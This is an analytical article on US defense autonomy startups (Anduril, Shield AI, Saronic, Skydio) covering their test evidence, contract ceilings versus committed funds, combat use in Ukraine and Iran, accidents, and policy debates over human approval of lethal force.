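In early December, Shield AI was still running the engine on the ground in Kansas. *X-BAT VTOL "Fighter" Drone Nears First Flight* (Newdick and Seck, 2026) reports that testing will begin with the aircraft on a tether and that the company expects free flight in February or March 2027. A tethered hop could still happen in December, but it would not demonstrate the difficult part, tipping from a vertical climb into level flight and back again to land.

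A slip of a few months is ordinary for a new aircraft, and starting on a tether is sensible. The later dates are harder to believe. Shield AI wants X-BAT to be ready for early operational use in 2029, and it expects to spend 2027 and 2028 building and testing different versions. That leaves little time to fix a serious problem with vertical landing, and Hivemind's record on other aircraft won't help much if the problem is in the engine nozzle.

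### Eight days at sea

Saronic has better test results. In 2026 the US Navy invited seven companies to demonstrate medium-sized uncrewed vessels at sea, and those that passed could receive production orders. Saronic's Marauder ran for eight days without a break and completed more than 140 scenarios. In some of them, according to Naval Today's *Saronic gets US Navy production contract for Marauder USV* (2026), the vessel tracked other ships, maneuvered around them and followed them without using active radar, which is the bearings problem described above.

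The Navy set the test for Saronic's Marauder, which makes it more credible than a company's own trial, and then placed an order. *US industry urged to 'build fast, build on time' after MUSV award* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the Navy chose three builders for 30 vessels. *Saronic Wins Navy Production Contract for 180-Foot Autonomous Surface Vessel* (Schuler, 2026) attributes the claim that Marauder completed every scenario "without failure" to Saronic, and the coverage does not explain what would have counted as a failure.

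Even a perfect score in 140 scenarios leaves considerable doubt. A vessel that fails in one scenario out of 200 has about an even chance of passing all 140, and one that fails in one out of 50 has about a 6 percent chance. These figures assume that the scenarios were independent and typical of real service. If many were variations on the same easy encounter, the result is weaker evidence of reliability.

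The published account also omits the distance, average speed, load and weather, though Saronic has given the number of scenarios. The Navy had asked for ships that could carry 25 metric tons of cargo 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots, in waves of up to about eight feet, according to The Maritime Executive's *Prototype Warfare* (2026). That voyage takes 100 hours, so eight days were more than enough for it. It is unclear whether the testing is over. Singsit reported in September that the first phase was complete, but *Prototype Warfare*, which appeared in late November, gives December as the expected end of the demonstrations.

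Its author, Josh Richards, argues that a long voyage demonstrates the vessel's engineering, but that repeated exercises with destroyers, supply ships and Marines after such trials would show how commanders can use it when communications fail. He is right, and those exercises might also show that the Navy needs a different kind of ship from the one it requested.

### An opponent who adapts

A single staged demonstration can prove that something is possible. The Fury flight, for example, proved that two companies' programs can share an aircraft. Proving reliability takes many trials in varied conditions. Performance against an enemy is even harder to measure, because the enemy looks for weaknesses the trials missed. If a camera system identifies 99 trucks out of 100, the enemy may learn why it missed the last one and disguise other trucks the same way. Since every copy of a drone runs the same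 software, one trick may then defeat the whole fleet, which weakens a16z's case for large numbers of cheap drones.

The public tests that have come closest to including a thinking opponent are dogfights run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In August 2020, a program from Heron Systems, a small company that Shield AI bought the following year, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. The program received its opponent's exact position at every moment, which no sensor on a real aircraft can provide. Between December 2022 and September 2023, DARPA and the Air Force flew software from several teams, including Shield AI, on the X-62A, a modified F-16, sometimes against a crewed F-16. DARPA said the safety pilots aboard the X-62A never had to take over during the dogfights, but it did not say who won. The trials showed that such software can maneuver safely close to another aircraft,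 but the human opponents had no chance to jam its sensors or spend months studying how it flies.

The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires realistic testing against "adaptive adversaries" who use practicable countermeasures. None of the published results for Fury or Marauder meets that standard. The military may have run tougher tests in secret, and it has good reason not to tell China which kinds of jamming work.

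### Who decides to use force

Both Anduril and Shield AI say that people should remain responsible for killing, but their founders differ on how far to limit autonomous weapons. Shield AI's Tseng, a former Navy SEAL, told TechCrunch in 2024 that American weapons would never be fully autonomous because neither Congress nor anyone else wanted that. In the same report, published that October, Anduril co-founder Trae Stephens said he wanted an accountable person involved in every decision that could be lethal. Palmer Luckey, also an Anduril co-founder, was less willing to rule out autonomous weapons. He asked what moral high ground there was in a land mine that cannot tell a school bus from a Russian tank. A company spokesperson later said Luckey did not mean that robots should kill on their own. In 2025 Luckey told the CBS program *60 Minutes* that all Anduril weapons have a kill switch.

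A kill switch is a weaker safeguard than requiring a person's approval before an attack, because with a kill switch the attack goes ahead unless someone notices a mistake in time and still has a working link to the weapon.

Saronic appears to have said less on the subject. It describes how people supervise the boat's operation remotely but doesn't say who would approve an attack, which is a practical question now that the Navy has used Corsairs in combat. Skydio sells its drones for scouting, so the people who act on the images decide whether to attack.

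American policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that a person approve every shot. What counts as "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the situation. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before troops receive them, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need, as Breaking Defense explained when the current policy came out. A weapon that attacks only targets a person has selected counts as "semi-autonomous" and skips these reviews. The Air Force and Anduril also call Fury semi-autonomous, but in Anduril's account of the jet's first flight, the word refers to how it flies, not to who picks its targets.

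A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update this directive and required yearly reviews, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defense secretary that a rushed update could endanger American troops and allies, and asked what would protect them if the update shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment. Shortening testing would be an especially poor choice given how little the public tests show. Congress may add its own rules. A Senate panel had approved some by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), though a panel's approval does not make them law.

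CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants the directive to cover the whole chain from sensor to weapon. With a product like Lattice, a tower may detect a vehicle, software may label it hostile and another program may assign a drone to it, all before an operator sees a request to approve the strike. Every weapon in that chain could count as semi-autonomous even if the operator has ten seconds and no independent way to check the label. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favors the narrower step of tightening the existing definitions. Outsiders can't easily judge which weapons either change would affect, because the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the policy, as DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) noted.

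Luckey's land mine comparison is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks less intelligent weapons are automatically more humane. Mines that target vehicles are still legal in most of the world, and one that could recognize a school bus would be an improvement. But the comparison leaves out another option for a military choosing software for Fury, which is to have a person approve each missile the jet fires. The best argument for doing without that person is practical: an enemy can jam the link, and some attacks, such as a volley of incoming missiles, leave no time to ask. This argument is persuasive for missile defense, where the targets are easy to recognize and have nobody aboard. It is much weaker for strikes on vehicles or people, where a mistake kills someone and waiting is often possible.

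Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) accepts that the Pentagon is serious about having a process but calls the directive "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks. Accountability is among its main concerns. If a machine picks the wrong target, the commander may not have foreseen the error, and the programmer may have known nothing about the place where the weapon was used. Supporters of the directive can answer that commanders are responsible for any weapon they launch. That argument holds only if the commander can roughly predict what the weapon will do, which again depends on realistic testing.

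Governments have argued over these points for 13 years, and international forums still have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On November 21, 2026, a UN arms conference in Geneva nevertheless agreed to start developing rules. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. If the experts take the full two years, they will finish in late 2028, more than a year after the Air Force expects to have chosen the software for its uncrewed jets.

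## Military orders, use in war and reported failures

News reports of a defense contract usually give one large figure, often the contract ceiling, which is the most the government may spend. The government commits, or "obligates", money only when it places an order, and the company must then build and deliver the equipment. A contract can therefore have a very high ceiling even though the government has committed little money and received no equipment.

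In March 2026, the Army gave Anduril its largest contract, worth up to $20 billion, which the U.S. Army (2026) described as a maximum and not an obligated amount. According to Breaking Defense's *Army awards Anduril counter-drone task order* (2026), Anduril's president, Matthew Steckman, said people had written to him as if the company had made $20 billion, but "there's no money attached to it". The contract sets prices and terms in advance, and any federal agency can order under it for five years, with an option for five more. The first order, for software to direct defenses against drones, was worth $87 million, or 0.4 percent of the maximum. The contract also absorbed 120 to 130 existing orders (Fortune, 2026), so part of the spending under it will be business Anduril already had.

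The table lists the main awards. Dashes mark figures that are undisclosed or unconfirmed.

| Company and award | Date | Ceiling or announced value | Known commitment | Known deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anduril, Army price-list contract | March 2026 | $20 billion | $87 million in the first order | — |
| Anduril, Australian Ghost Shark submarines | September 2025 | A$1.7 billion (about US$1.1 billion) | — | — |
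| Anduril, Marine Corps counter-drone systems | March 2025 | $642 million | — | — |
| Anduril, long-range border towers | December 2025 | $363 million | — | More than 40 of over 200, at last report |
| Anduril, Fury production | June 2026 | — | — | — |
| Saronic, Corsair boats for the Navy | May 2025 | $392 million, later $412 million | $197 million | — |
| Saronic, Marauder production | September 2026 | — | — | — |
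| Shield AI, V-BAT flights for the Coast Guard | 2024 | $198 million | — | — |
| Skydio, X10D drones for the Army | — | About $52 million | — | — |

### What the orders buy

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* says the decision to produce Fury, Anduril's uncrewed jet, came four months ahead of schedule. Anduril and General Atomics are to build at least 150 aircraft between them by the end of the decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. The Air Force has not said how it will divide them, and DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* (2026) adds that it disclosed neither the contract values nor the size of each batch. Anduril's own announcement, carried in Military Periscope's *Anduril’s FQ-44 Advances to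 Production* (2026), describes a first group of jets for further testing and a framework for later purchases. The contract is an advance for a company founded in 2017, but it does not mean that squadrons will soon receive combat-ready jets.

*CBP Awards Anduril $363 Million For Extended Range Surveillance Towers*, in Defense Daily, reports a one-year contract with Customs and Border Protection (CBP) for more than 200 towers. Anduril had delivered just over 40 and was building about 15 a month, so the rest would take roughly another ten months. The Australian government has ordered dozens of Ghost Sharks, large uncrewed submarines, after sharing the development cost with Anduril. That arrangement differs from the one Andreessen praised in 2019, in which Anduril carried all the research risk.

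Saronic's Corsair agreement with the Navy runs until May 2031. The Navy committed nearly $197 million two months after signing it, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy moves to buy autonomous maritime drones from Saronic via $392M OTA*. By February 2026, the agreement's ceiling had risen by 5 percent, but the commitment had not changed, according to HigherGov's contract record *N000242596305*. The Navy has not said how many boats it is buying. ABC News' *Unmanned drone boat rescues 2 US crew members* (2026) cites a Sacra estimate of $1.2 million per boat. At that price, the committed money would buy about 160 Corsairs and the full ceiling about 340.

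Those numbers are small compared with Saronic's factory plans. The company reported the capacity to build 1,000 Corsairs a year by March 2026 and wants to double it, according to Sandboxx's *Firm behind Navy drone which took out an Iranian sub* (2026). If the price estimate is about right, Saronic could fill the entire Navy agreement in four months. Sandboxx interprets the capacity figure as nearly three finished boats leaving the factory every day, but it is only what the factory could produce if it had the orders. Saronic is adding capacity well ahead of demand, which would be useful if a war started, but the unused capacity would be expensive if the orders didn't come.

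Accounts of how Saronic won the agreement differ. John Phelan, then secretary of the Navy, credited "real competition" in gCaptain's *U.S. Navy Awards Saronic $392M Contract for Autonomous Vessels*, while the contract record lists the award as sole source and not competed. Both could be true, because federal law lets an agency move from a prototype to production without a second competition if it chose the prototype competitively. Saronic held earlier prototype agreements with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys from technology companies. But the Navy had no rival bids when it agreed on the production price.

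Saronic's newer awards are harder to value. Schuler notes that the company disclosed neither the price nor the number of vessels in its Marauder contract. Schuler also reports that the Navy chose Saronic and two other yards to build prototype landing craft, with about $280.5 million committed across all three. Saronic plans to build them at a new Texas shipyard that opens in 2028, too late for the 2027 deadline in a16z's original case for the company. In November 2026, Saronic also won a prototype agreement for an uncrewed boat to carry supplies to Marines, according to MarineLink's *Saronic Contracted to Build Autonomous Low Profile Vessel (ALPV)* (2026).

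Skydio's orders are much smaller. Reports put one Army purchase of its X10D scouting drones at about $52 million. The U.S. Army's *Army Awards Skydio Inc. Contract for Tranche 2 Short-Range Reconnaissance Systems* (2025) announced an order in December without a price or quantity. It also says soldiers began receiving X10Ds in April 2025, after an urgent request, and that Skydio is one of several suppliers.

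Shield AI's Coast Guard contract is mostly for a service. Under nearly all its US military contracts, the company owns the V-BATs and its employees fly them for the customer (Mathews, 2025, *Shield AI took its drones from the ‘Batcave’ to the battlefield*). The number of aircraft delivered is therefore a poor measure of how well such a contract is going, and flying hours would be a better one.

### Revenue compared with the headlines

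Companies normally record revenue as they deliver products or do the work, so revenue is a better guide to present business than a contract ceiling. Anduril's revenue was reportedly $2.2 billion in 2025, about twice its 2024 figure. If federal agencies spent the Army contract's full $20 billion evenly over ten years, Anduril would receive $2 billion a year from it, nearly as much as its total 2025 revenue. The first order equals about 4 percent of that revenue. At a valuation of $61 billion, investors are paying about 28 times 2025 revenue, mostly for orders that governments have not yet placed.

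Shield AI projects at least $540 million in revenue for 2026, up from about $300 million, according to *Defense startup Shield AI is projecting more than $540 million in revenue* (Mathews, 2026). Even at its full ceiling, the Coast Guard contract would bring in about $40 million a year over five years, or 7 percent of the projection. Gary Steele, the chief executive, told Fortune he expected foreign customers to supply more than half of the company's business in 2025. The projection deserves some caution because Shield AI missed its 2025 target by $100 million.

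### The three-year claim

Andreessen Horowitz says that Anduril won a program of record after three years and that Saronic won one in under three. A program of record has a budget line, which makes continued funding more likely, though Congress can still cut it.

In July 2020, U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) gave a budget line to Anduril's surveillance towers, which alert Border Patrol agents to people and vehicles crossing the southwest border. CBP is part of the Department of Homeland Security, so the line was not in the defense budget. FedScoop's *CBP more than doubling autonomous sentry towers along Southwest border* described Anduril's work for the Air Force and Marines at that time as experimental. The company's first very large Pentagon contract, a counter-drone deal with Special Operations Command, came in January 2022, about four and a half years after its founding, which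 is fast for a new defense supplier. The border program also led to purchases. CBP had 60 towers in 2020, according to Defense Daily, and has since deployed more than 350 of the standard model.

Saronic started in 2022 and signed its Corsair production agreement in May 2025, less than three years later. It is less clear whether the deal was also a program of record. A production agreement does not need its own budget line, and a16z does not identify one. The contract record has "None" in the field for a defense program, but agencies don't always fill in these records carefully, so the entry is not conclusive.

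### Drones in Ukraine

Conditions in Ukraine were much harder than on any American test range, and these companies' early drones did poorly there. Russian jammers cut radio links and drowned out satellite signals, and drones flew off course or crashed. In April 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainians considered American models expensive and fragile. Adam Bry, Skydio's chief executive, acknowledged to the paper that his company's older drone had not been very successful at the front. Skydio had sent hundreds of drones to Ukraine. Its employees traveled there repeatedly, and the company designed the newer X10 with a radio that changes frequency when jammed. Ukraine then asked for thousands of X10s, but that request is not evidence of how well the drone performed once troops had it.

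Shield AI had the same problem, but there is better evidence that it fixed it. Its first V-BATs in Ukraine flew without Hivemind and could not operate through jamming, according to Nathan Michael, the company's chief technology officer. Engineers spent about eight months adding the software. In summer 2024, the drone flew for two days despite seven jammers meant to bring it down. It then flew a 60-mile mission through jammed airspace and found a Russian air defense system, which Ukrainian forces hit with a rocket. Mathews saw Ukrainian documents that recorded both tests as successes. These documents are the strongest outside evidence for any of the four companies' products in Ukraine, because they come from the people who had to rely on the drone.

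Shield AI counted more than 35 missions and 200 Russian targets identified in 2025. It had sent 16 V-BATs to Ukraine, most paid for by European governments, which works out to about two missions per drone that year. Ukrainian crews may have reserved the million-dollar aircraft for special tasks, or losses and repairs may have kept some out of use. The company's figures don't include failed flights or lost aircraft, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate.

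Anduril's record there looks worse. Palmer Luckey has said that the company had equipment in Ukraine by the second week of the war. But The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that soldiers in Ukraine's security service, the SBU, stopped using Anduril's Altius attack drones in 2024 after finding that they crashed and missed their targets. Anduril answered that such problems are normal in weapons development. That is a reasonable defense of a prototype, but soldiers were trying to use these weapons at the front. The report covers only one service, though, and other Ukrainian units may have had better results.

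A combat report, like a staged demonstration, can show only that a machine worked at least once, though jamming at the front is harsher than in most exercises. To judge reliability, outsiders would need to know how many machines crews launched, how many came back and what the crews would have achieved with a cheaper drone. They would also need to know how much the software did, since a V-BAT that finds a missile launcher may have searched for it independently or followed a route that an operator drew. Companies have reason to publicize missions that went well, and unhappy users have reason to tell reporters about those that went badly.

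### Saronic's boats in the Iran war

On June 8, 2026, an Army Apache helicopter went down off Oman, and a Navy Corsair, a vessel made by Saronic, found the two crew members. They climbed aboard, and the boat carried them to where a helicopter could hoist them up. The military reported that both were out of the water within about two hours. Tech Times' *Defense Tech Funding Smashes Records* (2026) covered the rescue that month, but its headline described Saronic's vessels as joining "active combat".

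A month later, on July 12, three Corsairs loaded with explosives hit the naval base at Bandar Abbas. In *U.S. Sea Drones Strike Submarine and Ship Maintenance Facility in Iran* (2026), CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, called the attack the first American use of sea drones in combat. A 24-second video released by CENTCOM shows boats approaching the docks and then three explosions, according to Breaking Defense's *In first, US uses sea drones in combat in Iran strikes* (2026). Saronic confirmed that the boats were a military version of the Corsair, according to WorkBoat's *US-built USV strikes Iran in first combat use*.

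The strike did limited damage. CENTCOM said the attack had degraded Iran's ability to attack shipping. The Maritime Executive's *Iranian Submarine Force Consigned to History* (2026) found that it destroyed a hoist and the midget submarine in it, and that earlier attacks had already heavily damaged the maintenance building. By then, the US had put most of Iran's submarine force out of action. Three boats at Sacra's estimated price cost about $3.6 million, which is cheap for destroying a submarine and equipment used to repair others. But the port had been under attack for months, so the result is weak evidence of how Corsairs would perform against a Chinese harbor with its defenses intact.

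The strike also provides little evidence about autonomy. A Corsair can navigate by itself or follow a remote operator's commands, and CENTCOM did not say which method was used. The video includes a view from a boat's bow, which would fit either.

Drone boats from BlackSea, a Maryland company that competes with Saronic, were also used in the war. They had logged more than 450 hours on patrol, according to a Reuters report that ThePrint carried in March. Shield AI's Brandon Tseng would not say whether V-BATs had flown over Iran. Israeli forces used the company's older indoor drone, Nova, in October 2023 to explore Hamas tunnels under Gaza.

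### Accidents and failed exercises

In the best-documented accident, during a 2024 test with the US Navy, a V-BAT tipped over, and a sailor who rushed to catch it grabbed the propeller and lost the tips of three fingers. Mathews obtained a summary of the Navy's investigation, which found that Shield AI's preflight briefing lacked sufficient emergency instructions and that its training for tip-overs included no practical exercise. Because of a weak phone signal, people at the site took 45 minutes to reach emergency services. Shield AI says that a qualified employee treated the sailor immediately and that the company then arranged transport to a hospital.

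The Navy grounded the V-BAT for two weeks. Shield AI added a warning near the propeller and introduced hands-on training, and later developed a way for the drone to take off and land without anyone standing near it. The last change is the most convincing because it removes the danger rather than relying on people to remember it. Shield AI blames the accident for its $100 million revenue shortfall in 2025, saying that customers delayed purchases during the investigation. Ryan Tseng, its chief executive at the time, denied that the company had deeper safety problems.

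Saronic's known accident was a collision with a BlackSea drone boat during a Navy test off California in July 2025. Reuters reported that one of the two boats stalled and the other ran into its side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. Weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the sea. Reuters' sources blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from other suppliers. The Pentagon paused a contract with L3Harris, one of those suppliers. Saronic does not appear to have explained the collision publicly.

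Anduril's Lattice had trouble in a similar exercise in May 2025, also on BlackSea's boats. In November, The Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen boats running the software had rejected their commands and stopped, and that sailors had warned the failures could lead to deaths. The boats stopped as a safety measure, which is better than racing ahead, but a stationary boat at night is also dangerous. The Pentagon wants to combine hardware and software from competing companies, and the 2025 exercises suggest that the connections between them need as much testing as the products themselves. Fury's 2026 flight with two companies' software went better, though it involved one aircraft and a standard written for the purpose.

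The same report described engine damage to a Fury during a ground test in summer 2025 and an August test of Anvil, Anduril's drone interceptor, that started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. Anduril replied that such incidents were typical of development and did not reveal fundamental flaws. Fury first flew that October, months late, a delay that Defense One (2026) attributes to Anduril's insistence on semi-autonomous software from the start. Fury's later flights and production contract support Anduril's reply, but no comparable evidence for Altius has come from Ukraine.

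Saronic also seems to have improved later. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told Sandboxx in April 2026 that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg had at first found the new companies' products lacking. Smith said Saronic fixed its product "on their own dime". His account is second-hand, but he has no obvious reason to flatter the company, and the account supports Andreessen's claim that these firms bear some of the cost of their own mistakes.

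### A new command for drones

In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters to unite the military's scattered drone efforts. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a November 30 memo sets a target of October 1, 2027 for the command to begin operating. The Pentagon plans to consult Congress by the end of December on powers to buy equipment and to send the president its choice of commander by January 7. Congress must authorize a new command of this kind. If no law passes, according to the memo, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary", which might allow a weaker version to start on time.

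The memo does not include any drone orders, and the command has no published purchasing budget. If Congress gives it money and the power to buy, it could become the steady customer that a16z has asked for. But the command's mission is to field "cost-effective" machines while "winning the cost exchange", meaning that the enemy should spend more to stop a weapon than the US spends to send it. A V-BAT costs about $1 million and a Corsair slightly more by Sacra's estimate, while the Ukrainian drones that inspired much of this policy can cost a thousand dollars. A commander who takes that mission literally may spend much of the money on simpler machines from other companies, leaving less for some of a16z's.
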